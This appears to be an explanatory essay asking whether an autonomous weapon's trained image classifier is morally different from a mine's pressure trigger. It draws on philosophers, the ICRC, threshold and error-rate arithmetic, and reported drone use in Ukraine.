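# Is an autonomous weapon's trained classifier more than a sensor trigger?

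## What does it mean to ask whether a weapon decides or is merely triggered?

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. The land mine is an old and simple example. A soldier buries an anti-vehicle mine under a road and leaves. Days or months later a lorry drives over it, the lorry's weight presses down a plate, and the mine explodes. A newer example is a drone that a soldier launches towards a stretch of countryside. The drone's camera feeds images to a program that has learned from example pictures what tanks look like. The program labels one vehicle a tank, and the drone dives into it. In both cases the person who deployed the weapon knew roughly what it would do, but nobody picked out the vehicle it destroyed or the people inside.

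People tend to say that the drone "decided" to attack and that the mine just went off. The word "decided" may mark a real difference between the two weapons, or it may just be how we talk about complicated machines. If the drone's program is an elaborate pressure plate, then whatever is wrong with the drone was already wrong with the mine, and the old arguments about mines should cover both. If it is something more, the drone may raise moral problems that no mine ever did. Governments have yet to agree on binding rules. A News reported that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave their experts two more years to work on the matter.

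### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law governing conduct in war, defines autonomous weapons by what they do. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how they work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or sound. The weapon compares the measurement with a "target profile", a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and releases force if they match. The definition does not specify how the weapon makes the comparison or require artificial intelligence, so it includes mines, which the ICRC calls "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

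A missile that steers itself towards a tank chosen by a gunner is not autonomous in this sense, because the gunner selected the target. Nor is a program that only recommends targets to an officer. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, an expert group of states draws a similar line. Attackers who name a particular enemy formation have chosen the target themselves, but if they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to strike, the weapon counts as autonomous. The drone and the mine both fit Neil Davison's description in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer for the ICRC: "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user."

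The two weapons differ in the part that turns a measurement into an explosion. The mine has a sensor trigger, a device that fires when a measured quantity, such as weight, heat or sound, meets a preset condition. The drone has a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories using a rule learned from labelled examples rather than written by a programmer.

The drone case is close to current practice. Elena Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) describes the Hornet, a drone that Ukrainian forces launch towards a designated area and that can then identify and track targets on its own. An analyst told reporters that its developers had trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. How far such weapons work without a person is harder to establish. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position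 using only drones and ground robots* (April 2026) cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that handled everything from finding a target to striking it by itself.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry had described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treated it as unconfirmed. If the description is right, those drones were in one respect closer to a minefield than to the drone in the opening example, because a weapon set to hit everything it finds hardly needs to tell a tank from a lorry.

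### Differences in kind and differences of degree

Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) places these weapons on a spectrum. At one end are anti-personnel mines, which "decide" when to explode by means of a pressure sensor (the quotation marks are Sparrow's). At the other end are human beings, along with a still theoretical artificial intelligence that would have all their capacities. If we think of autonomous weapons as sophisticated landmines, Sparrow writes, "it may be hard to see what all the fuss is about". If we call a weapon autonomous only when it has human capacities, there is again little to worry about, since in 2016 nobody knew how to build one. The interesting weapons lie in between, too complex to count as mines but well short of human capacities.

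To mark off that middle region, Sparrow adopted a working definition in which an autonomous weapon identifies possible targets and chooses among them without human oversight, and is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about which objects or people it will attack "and why". The "why" distinguishes these weapons from mines. Sparrow grants that nobody knows in advance whom a mine will kill either, but afterwards the explanation is simply that something heavy enough pressed the plate. With a weapon that relies on machine learning, which is his paradigm case, an investigator might have every image the camera took and still struggle to explain why the weapon struck one vehicle and ignored the one behind it.

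The gradual progression from the pressure plate through the heat-seeking missile to the classifier leaves open whether a weapon with a classifier decides or is merely triggered, because things on a continuum can still differ in kind. There is no single day on which a child becomes answerable for its conduct, yet an adult is answerable and a newborn is not.

The mine and the drone differ in kind only if one has a property that the other lacks, and that property changes what people may do with the weapon or who is responsible for the result. The drone's propellers don't count, because they have no bearing on whether a killing is right or wrong. A soldier lying in ambush beside the same road does have a property that the mine lacks and that changes who bears the blame. The soldier can recognise that the approaching lorry is full of refugees and refuse to fire, and a court can try the soldier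 who fires anyway. A mine cannot refuse, and it would make no sense to put one on trial. The drone's classifier clearly has something the mine's pressure plate lacks, which is a learned rule. The dispute is over whether that rule changes what people may do with the drone or who is responsible for the result.

Two devices differ in degree, by contrast, when both have some property, such as accuracy, but one has more of it. Suppose that ten tanks and ninety civilian lorries use a road. If there were enough mines for every vehicle to hit one, the mines would destroy all hundred, ninety of them wrongly. Drones with a classifier that recognises nine of the ten tanks and mistakes two of the ninety lorries for tanks would destroy eleven vehicles, two of them wrongly. That is a vast improvement, and anyone choosing between the weapons should care about it. But on a road with ten tanks and nine hundred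 lorries, the same drones would destroy nine tanks and twenty lorries, because the classifier's error rate is the same and there are ten times as many lorries.

Much of the practical argument about autonomous weapons concerns degree. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose case Sparrow discusses at length, holds that robots may come to respect the rules of war better than soldiers do, because fear and anger will not sway them and their designers can make them accept more risk to be sure of a target. Arkin need only show that robots would make fewer mistakes, not that they are a new kind of thing. Sparrow answers that the average soldier is arguably the wrong standard, since someone who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by saying that others typically kill three. Better engineering would not end this disagreement, because it is about whether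 ethics is a matter of counting deaths or of what we owe each person.

A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't require a difference in kind between a classifier and a sensor trigger. States prohibited anti-personnel mines in 1997 because mines harm civilians and their effects are hard to control, without anyone having to show that a pressure plate decides anything.

### Four separate questions

When people ask whether a weapon "decides", they are usually asking several things at once. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sorts the common ethical objections into three. The first is that robots of the near future will fail to make the distinctions that the law of war requires. The second is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control a person's life and death, however advanced the machine. The third is that it may be difficult or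 impossible to hold anyone responsible when something goes wrong. The first objection is one of degree, at least on its face, since better machines would weaken it. The other two could each rest on a different difference in kind, and four questions need separating before either is clear.

Asking whether a weapon decides can mean asking whether it is a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and deserve blame or praise. Computer scientists use "agent" more loosely, for almost any program that takes in information and acts on it. A drone can easily be an agent in their sense without being anything like a moral agent, but the two senses are easy to confuse. Article 36 (2016), a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, warned diplomats about this confusion. Delegates often worry about whether a weapon will be able to apply the law, and Article 36 replied that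 machines don't apply legal rules. A weapon that strikes a heat pattern typical of armoured vehicles carries out a process that a commander anticipated when judging whether the attack was lawful. Sparrow sets a high bar for moral agency, since judging whether a killing is murder requires understanding ideas such as intention, rights, legitimacy and justice. A drone's image classifier may have only a few dozen categories, such as "tank" and "lorry".

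Whether the weapon is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong, is a separate question. Babies and dogs are moral patients but not moral agents; it would be absurd to blame a baby, for example. Many philosophers tie being a moral patient to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If a drone were sentient, its owners might wrong it by sending it to crash into a tank. But its sentience wouldn't show whether it had reasons for the attack, and it wouldn't obviously make the attack better or worse for the tank's crew. The three objections that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list all concern human beings, as victims or as people who should answer for what happened, and not whether the weapon itself can be wronged.

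Another question is whether the people who built, launched or ordered the weapon remain responsible for what it does. Much of the debate about this concerns "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's attacks to be answerable for them. Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013. The requirement grew out of two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, does not really have control. The second premise implies that having a person press the button is not enough. One of the concept's originators, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, held that it is not always necessary either, because the control in question is a set of processes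 and rules rather than physical control of the weapon.

When control fails, the result may be a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Such a gap can arise even if the machine is not an agent. Suppose the drone hits a school bus although the programmers tested the classifier carefully and the commander had every reason to trust it. Perhaps no person is at fault, and the drone is no more capable of guilt than a mine. The person who buried a mine can hardly claim surprise, since everyone knows that a pressure plate fires at anything heavy enough, so responsibility seems easier to assign for the mine. But Article 36 also points out that, in equally complex surroundings, control shrinks as a weapon operates over a larger area and for a longer time. By that measure, people have far less control over a mine that lies in a field for thirty years than over a drone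 whose battery lasts half an hour.

The remaining question is whether the people killed suffer a wrong that a human gunner would not have done them. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies a tank and the law permits its destruction. Sparrow builds a case that the crew is still wronged in this way, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at them as a person. When a weapon picks its own target, nobody seems to stand in that relation to the victim. But as Sparrow recognizes, this reasoning treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is a tool, the relation holds between the victims and the officer who launched it, much as it does when a missile officer fires at map coordinates a thousand kilometres away without knowing who is there.

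Even if there is a special wrong here, it may only be a pro tanto objection, a real moral reason against an act that other reasons can outweigh. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing but still owes the friend an apology. Similarly, a commander might have a genuine reason not to kill by classifier and a stronger reason to do it, because more people would die otherwise. Sparrow asks for something firmer, a treaty that treats autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, however well they perform.

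Whether a weapon has agency, who answers for its killings, and whether those killings are a special wrong are separate questions, as Sparrow's fallback position shows. He concedes that at least some of the autonomous weapons then being designed would have no agency and would arguably just transmit their commanders' intentions. He still thinks that using them disrespects the people they kill, because most of us see death by robot as treating a human being like vermin, somewhat as we see mutilating a corpse as disrespectful. On this view, a killing can be a special wrong even if the weapon is a mere tool and its commander is fully answerable. But the wrong depends partly on convention, and conventions about weapons change. The comparison with landmines need not reassure anyone either, since Sparrow observes that people already feel uneasy about landmines and that noticing the likeness might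 simply make them more uneasy.

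## What happens inside a mine, a homing weapon and a trained classifier before they fire?

How much the drone's learned rule adds beyond what a pressure plate does depends on what each device does between sensing something and firing. This section follows that process through four weapons, starting with the simplest.

The input to a pressure mine is a force. Designers of an anti-vehicle mine choose a level of force that a heavy vehicle will reach and a person on foot will not. Let x be the input, s(x) the score a device calculates from it, and t the threshold at which the device acts. The mine fires if s(x) is at or above t. Its score is the force itself, so no calculation is needed.

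Weapons that home on sound must also steer towards it. The Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo, first used in combat in May 1943, did this with underwater microphones around its middle that picked up the noise of a German submarine. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a history and set of proposed rules by a former US deputy defence secretary, counts it as the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions. People still chose the submarine. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, also selected the target. It sat anchored in deep water with an upward-pointing sonar, ignored ships on the surface, and released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound signature of a Soviet submarine. According to Work, American weapons of this type compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack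 anything outside it. In that case, the score measures how closely a sound matches an entry in the library.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, has only seconds to act, so its crew can put it into an automatic mode. Its radar measures an object's speed and direction, and its computer checks whether these fit something about to hit the ship. The several conditions in this check can easily be combined into one threshold. Each condition has a margin, meaning by how much the object meets or misses it, and the score is the smallest margin. The gun fires if the score is zero or more. Two American air-defence systems of the 1980s, Patriot and Aegis, reportedly have similar modes. Their crews can take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

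A camera produces a much larger input, a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of every point in the picture. Nobody knows how to write by hand a formula that reliably identifies a tank from such a grid. A trained classifier does this with a very long calculation, in which thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how much each part of the input counts. The calculation produces a score between 0 and 1, and the drone attacks if the score is at least t.

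All four weapons fire if s(x) ≥ t. This shared form does not show that the classifier is only a complicated pressure plate, because anyone can describe any yes-or-no behaviour this way. Even a particular soldier fits the formula if every situation in which the soldier would shoot scores 1, every other situation scores 0, and t is one half. If the weapons differ in some way that matters, the difference will be in how each one produces its score.

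### How training sets the score

Engineers start with a large set of pictures that people have labelled, say "tank" or "not a tank", and a program whose weights are random, so its first scores are worthless. They run a picture through the program, compare the score with the label, and adjust every weight slightly to bring the score closer to the label. After many repetitions, pictures of tanks mostly get high scores and other pictures mostly get low ones. The engineers can then delete the pictures, because only the weights go into the drone.

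In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the drone's computer compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier. That is a fair description of CAPTOR's library, but it is only loosely true of a trained classifier, which doesn't store examples.

The score has a definite meaning if training goes well. A common method penalises the program by −ln s when the picture shows a tank and by −ln(1 − s) when it does not, so that a confident mistake costs a great deal. Suppose 100 training pictures look alike to the program and 70 of them show tanks. If it gives them all the score s, its average penalty is −0.7 ln s − 0.3 ln(1 − s), which is smallest when s = 0.7. The score therefore tends towards a frequency, the share of similar-looking training pictures that showed a tank. (Real networks often come out more confident than this.)

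That frequency comes from the training pictures, not the battlefield. Suppose half of the training pictures showed tanks, and the classifier gives an object a score of 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. On the real road only 20 objects in 1,000 are tanks, so the odds before classification are 1 to 49, compared with 1 to 1 in training. The classifier's result raises them to 19 to 49, a probability of about 28 per cent. Reading 0.95 as "95 per cent sure" would be badly wrong, even though the classifier had done what it was trained to do.

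A classifier can also correctly label an object as a tank when it is not a lawful target. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French retells the story of a US Marine colonel in Somalia in 1992 who had orders to destroy three tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As the Americans approached, the tanks' turrets turned towards them. The colonel's men begged for permission to fire, but he refused. Then the hatches opened, and children who had been playing in the abandoned tanks climbed out.

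### What the threshold implies about costs

Whoever sets t has to weigh two kinds of mistake against each other. Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful target, B the value of attacking a lawful target and C the cost of attacking anything else, and count holding fire as zero. On average an attack is worth pB − (1 − p)C, which is more than zero only if

p > C/(B + C).

If a wrong attack is as bad as a correct one is good, then under the formula the weapon should fire at any target more likely than not to be lawful. If the harm of a wrong attack is 99 times the benefit of a correct one, so that C = 99B, the probability that the target is lawful has to exceed 99B/100B, or 0.99.

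Every threshold implies some such ratio. If a team sets a drone to fire at a probability of 0.9 because that figure gave good results in trials, it has in effect treated a wrong attack as nine times as bad as a correct one is good. The drone contains only the threshold, with no record of B or C. The same is true of the mine, whose designers also had to decide how many lorries they would put at risk in order to catch a tank. An army that uses the weapon has to pick some t, and so has to act as if C were a number, though anyone who agrees with Sparrow that the ethics of killing is not a matter of counting will object to treating it as one.

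Even accurate classifiers can fall far short of a demanding threshold. Suppose a fleet of drones has a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of lawful targets and mistakes 2 per cent of everything else for a target. If the drones search an area containing 1,000 objects, 20 of them lawful targets, they attack 19 of the targets and about 20 of the other 980 objects. Roughly half of all the attacks are wrong, compared with the one in a hundred allowed when C = 99B.

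Suppose the engineers trained the classifier on summer footage and the army launches the drones in winter, when snow blurs outlines and farmers have put tarpaulins over their machinery. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. If it raises the false-alarm rate from 2 to 10 per cent, and the drones still recognise 95 per cent of the real targets, they wrongly attack 98 objects. If the army instead sends the drones against an armoured column, where half of the objects are lawful targets, a much smaller share of the attacks is wrong, even though the classifier is the same.

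| Situation | Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | False-alarm rate | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside, as in training | 20 | 2% | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| Countryside, after distribution shift | 20 | 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Armoured column | 500 | 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |

Even the armoured column does not reach 99 per cent. The army could raise the threshold t, which would reduce false alarms but miss more real targets. If a stricter threshold cut the hit rate to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000, the drones in the first row would average 12 correct attacks and 0.1 wrong ones, and would reach 99 per cent. Only testing can establish whether a particular classifier can be that strict and still find targets, and a test in July may be a poor guide to its performance in January.

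A mine's error rate depends on its surroundings in the same way. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road. Twenty are military targets, all heavy enough to set off an anti-vehicle mine, and 400 of the 980 civilian vehicles are also heavy enough. The chance that the first vehicle to set it off is a lawful target is 20 in 420, or less than 5 per cent. If the same mine is on a track inside a closed military zone, where 18 of every 20 heavy vehicles are tanks, the chance is 90 per cent. Distribution shift can affect mines too. At harvest time, more civilian vehicles are heavy enough to set off the mine because farmers are towing loaded trailers.

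Weapon designers have long understood that the risk of a false alarm depends on where and how long a weapon searches. The CAPTOR mine had an extremely low risk of attacking the wrong thing, in Work's judgment, largely because there were no civilian objects at the depth where it was laid, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a loitering munition that American engineers developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles (or more if it stayed closer to the launch point and saved fuel) and attack whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A larger area contains more objects that are not missile launchers, and the weapon could mistake any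 of them for one.

### What changes when the rule is learned

The classifier has so far resembled a better pressure plate, but its behavior in a new place is harder to predict. An army considering mining a different road can watch the traffic, estimate what the vehicles weigh, and work out which would set off a mine, because the mine's specification states the force required. CAPTOR's engineers could at least go through the list of signatures in its library. A trained classifier has no such document, and an engineer can print out every weight in the model and still not know which pictures will score above t without running them through the program.

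According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts who examined the computer of a crashed Russian drone found it unencrypted and could see from the code which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. They learned the names of the categories, but could not have learned from those alone what other objects the drone might put in them.

Such confusions arise because every trigger relies on a proxy. A pressure plate uses weight as a proxy for "enemy vehicle", and CAPTOR used a sound as a proxy for "Soviet submarine". The designers chose those proxies and knew roughly how they would fail, but training can leave a classifier with a proxy that nobody chose.

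The standard illustration is a 2016 experiment by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, which French describes. They trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies on just 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers built in the flaw deliberately to see whether people would spot it. Their subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course, and French says that far too many of them trusted the classifier until they learned what it was responding to.

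The classifier was tiny and its makers had rigged the examples, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident in a system trained on thousands of hours of footage. It does show how it can happen. Training rewards any feature that separates the labels, relevant or not. If most of the tanks in a set of pictures stand in mud and most of the lorries stand on tarmac, mud will raise the score. Testing on more pictures from the same set will not reveal the problem, because the tanks in those pictures mostly stand in mud too.

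A trained classifier can make mistakes very unlike human ones. French cites researchers at MIT who slightly altered images and objects and got Google's software to take a tabby cat for a bowl of guacamole and a turtle for a rifle. Those errors took deliberate effort to produce, but an enemy in war has good reason to make that effort. A commander who knows that lorries set off mines can keep mines off lorry routes, but is unlikely to foresee that a drone might mistake a turtle for a rifle. This makes it harder to take precautions, which matters for whether the commander can fairly answer for what the drone does.

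A classifier whose errors are hard to foresee may still make fewer of them than people do. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused, and people had made most of the misidentifications. Work expects AI to reduce the total number of such mistakes, but concedes that it is brittle in unexpected circumstances. French replies, in effect, that besides the total, it matters morally what kinds of errors a system makes and whom they harm.

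### Two ways to get from an image to an attack

In the simpler design, the classifier only produces a label and a score. A few lines of hand-written code then start an attack if the label is on the list of targets, the score is at least a threshold t and the drone is inside the permitted area. Anyone with access to the code can read the list and the value of t, and an officer could change either before launch. When an attack goes wrong, investigators can find out whether the classifier mislabeled the object or the label should never have been on the list.

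Engineers could instead train a single end-to-end network to go straight from the camera image to "fire" or "hold fire". If they trained it to copy human gunners in recorded engagements, it would pick up the gunners' mistakes along with their skill. If they trained it with rewards and penalties in a simulator, B and C would be the sizes of those rewards and penalties. After training, the influence of B and C would be spread across all the weights, and neither would appear as a number that someone could look up.

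The end-to-end model still fits the formula, since its last step produces a number and the weapon fires if that number is high enough. But the number now stands for "fire", whereas the classifier's score stood for "tank". No step in the calculation has to identify the object as a tank, and there is no list of targets to inspect. After a bad attack, investigators would know that the output was wrong but have little idea which part of the process had failed. For people who suspect that a learned system could have something like reasons of its own, this model is a better candidate than a classifier with a hand-written rule, though a system can be hard to inspect without having reasons.

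The drones that reporters and analysts have described in Ukraine seem to use the simpler design. The Russian drone's code listed categories of target, and the American-made Hornet learned to recognize its targets from footage.

### What is known about classifiers on the battlefield

In most AI-guided drones in the Ukraine war, a person still picks the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one made by a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law. A pilot flew the drone by hand, selected a car on a dirt road and waited for a red flash on the monitor, which meant the drone had locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew the rest of the way using a network trained on hours of combat footage. The software takes over for the last 500 metres. The company's head, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, called such drones "just sort of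 calculators", no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of shells. That description is reasonable for a weapon that follows a car someone has chosen, but less obviously right for one that chooses the car. Azhnyuk told NPR that drones able to designate their own targets were not unthinkable some years ahead.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. Jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and a drone, but a drone that navigates autonomously can finish the flight without it. The figure therefore measures how often drones reach a target, even if it is the wrong one. CSIS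 adds that Ukrainian forces expected hits within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

Armies have little reason to publish the false-alarm rates used in the worked example, so evidence of distribution shift in the field is mostly indirect. CSIS found that recognition software needed a continuous supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy changed its camouflage and decoys. Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain them quickly. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, operators in mid-2025 still had to identify targets for their drones or retrain the models for new or complex surroundings. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly with a vehicle driving over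 uneven ground. Accuracy clearly falls when conditions change, but it is unknown how far, whether from 2 per cent false alarms to 3 or to 10.

The best-documented case of a weapon choosing its own target is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent it towards the station and left its software to pick the exact target on arrival, probably a propane tank. They noted that the drones in the attack had no antennas for contact with an operator and sent out no radio signals. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas would not prove much on their own, because a drone on a pre-programmed route does not need them either. The code that listed types of target is stronger evidence, but the two wrecks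 that reporters saw were not the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that these, "if confirmed", would be the first documented civilian deaths from such a Russian system.

If the investigators are right, a classification error did not cause the deaths. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to steer around a building near a petrol station and blew up there before reaching its target. The people who built and sent the drone had apparently put the station's propane tanks on the list of things to attack, so a higher threshold would not have helped, and even a perfect classifier would have found the tanks. One Ukrainian drone expert told reporters that the system was a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Training in a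 simulator is an obvious source of distribution shift, though nobody has shown that it played a part in this attack.

Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded in April that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone called the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found no parts in captured V2Us that would let an operator control them, and soldiers had seen them select targets and fly in coordinated groups. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said the country had also tested a fully autonomous system, using it against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea for several months without civilian casualties (La Nación, *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*). Fuel depots are about as easy as targets get for a classifier, because they are large and stationary and few harmless things look like them.

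Hornets probably account for the largest numbers. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Ukraine used more than 10,000 in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The source did not say how often a person had picked out the individual vehicle first. If the software made the choice in most of the strikes, a 1% error rate would mean more than fifty wrong attacks in those three months.

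The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in 2024 produced even less data. Small Wars Journal traces the account to one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kokhanovskyy says that the ten drones sent back no video and had no link to anyone. Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. No one could have calculated a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, because no one knew which objects had come into the drones' view without being attacked, or how the software had classified the truck.

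## Is an autonomous weapon only a tool of the people who set it up?

Nobody knows how the drones' software classified the truck they hit near Chasiv Yar. On the instrument view, an autonomous weapon only carries out people's decisions, so the classification doesn't affect who attacked the truck. The soldiers who launched the drones attacked it, just as soldiers who mine a road attack whoever drives over a mine.

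Before a drone takes off, people choose the categories of target, set the classifier's threshold, and pick the area and time. After that, the drone's actions depend only on those choices and on what its camera records. It does not consider whether it should attack tanks at all, and it cannot stop partway because the war has come to seem unjust.

The people who launch a drone often can't predict what it will hit, but that doesn't mean the drone decides. A pocket calculator does only what its makers built it to do, even when it multiplies two ten-digit numbers whose product nobody has worked out before. Kevin Jon Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Tim McFarland making the same point about weapons. A machine may work out its own response to a situation that no programmer imagined, but it does so with a method its programmers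 gave it, so it is "just an instrument of the will of its developers" and of the people who use it.

Training seems to be a problem for the view that an autonomous weapon is only a tool, because no programmer wrote the classifier's rule. A defender of this view can reply that people chose the pictures, labels and training method, then judged the result good enough to put in a weapon. Similarly, a brewer is responsible for bad beer despite not having designed the yeast's chemistry.

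If all this is right, campaigners' common objection that autonomous weapons hand decisions about life and death to machines makes no sense. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, whom Heller quotes, argues that if the weapon has made no decision, its operator cannot have delegated one.

### Robillard's dilemma

The philosopher Michael Robillard used the instrument view to attack the argument from the responsibility gap. His 2017 essay *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* sets out that argument in four steps. To wage war ethically, people must be able to hold someone responsible for the harm it causes. Neither the programmers nor the commanders can justly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The weapon cannot be responsible either. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

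Robillard replies that the weapon either is or isn't an agent "in the morally relevant sense," meaning one that can guide itself by moral reasons and evidence, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests.

If an autonomous weapon is not an agent, whether anyone is to blame for its mistakes depends on what people knew or should have known and on whether they could have acted differently. If a drone hits an ambulance in January, for example, the testers are to blame if they knew that its classifier had been trained only on summer footage and passed it anyway. So is an officer who read their warning and launched the drone regardless. But if nobody could have foreseen the mistake, the harm was an accident, as when a shell with a hidden crack veers off and hits a house. Nobody is to blame for that, and it doesn't show that artillery is wrong in principle.

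If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, as a human participant would. It might also have rights, in which case switching it off, reprogramming it or sending it to war could seriously wrong it. Robillard favours the other answer, that there are "no killer robots, just us", but he allows that the weapon could turn out to be an agent.

Either way, someone or something is responsible for any wrongful harm. Critics who see a responsibility gap must assume that the weapon is enough of an agent to take responsibility away from people but not enough of one to bear it. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, calls this idea incoherent because the weapon would make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Robillard also thinks the idea does practical harm, because designers and officers who believe that the machine's actions have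 nothing to do with their own have less reason to ask what they did wrong.

Robillard says that if an autonomous weapon is not an agent, we should think of it as an institution in physical form. In an office, one clerk might compare aerial photographs with a checklist, another might check the location against a map, and a third might stamp the form that sends out a missile. Software could follow exactly the same steps. For Robillard, it makes no moral difference whether a computer or office workers carry out the procedure. If it kills the wrong people, we should look at who designed it, who approved it and who kept using it.

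The comparison is persuasive about the procedure, since a bad checklist is equally bad on paper and in code. But a clerk, unlike the software, might notice a school's name on the side of a vehicle and refuse to stamp the form, even though the form has no box for such things. If no clerk ever does this, the office and the software produce the same results, but the office still contains people who could have refused. So the comparison doesn't show that software replaces everything the clerks were there for.

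### Choosing a kind of target

Heller, a professor of international law, uses the instrument view against a different objection, that killing requires a moral judgment only human beings can make. In his view, people who raise this objection assume that the weapon "decides" much as a soldier does, and so unintentionally treat it as human. In fact, people decide which kinds of person or object the weapon will attack. They might give it a rule to fire if the camera image matches one in the database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise to keep searching. Because the rule is general, nobody can list its victims in advance, which makes the weapon seem to have a will of its own.

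Heller grants that choosing a kind of target is different from choosing a particular target. A person with a rifle usually aims at someone in particular. In 2018 the Red Cross based an objection on this difference. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know which armoured vehicle it will strike, where in the search area, or when in the next few hours. The Red Cross said it can therefore be argued that this person isn't applying their intent to each attack.

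Heller answers that this would condemn weapons and tactics that armies have long used without ethical objection, although the people using them don't choose the individuals they may kill. A helicopter crew that picks up a sonar contact can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which goes after any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine attacked any Soviet submarine that came close enough. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a place where they suspect the enemy is hiding so that anyone there will move or shoot back. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at any given target.

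The examples refute the claim that an attacker must pick out each victim. They do less to defend a drone that searches for tanks along a busy road, because in most of them the attackers know something that partly makes up for not knowing the individual. The helicopter crew knows that something is in the water at that moment. Soldiers who fire into a treeline have chosen the treeline and the time, and can stop when a farmer runs out of it. CAPTOR is the most like the drone because it waited for months with nobody watching, but it was at a depth with no civilian objects to hit. An officer who sends a drone to search a district for several hours has none of these advantages. Heller could accept this and still say that the drone differs from older weapons only in degree.

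### The role that the machine takes over

Schwarz and Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war, replied to Heller in a symposium on his article. They agree that autonomous weapons don't decide as people do, and say that critics never needed to claim otherwise. They object that the machine fills a role that has depended on human judgement until now, so when the drone replaces a soldier, the judgement the soldier would have made is lost.

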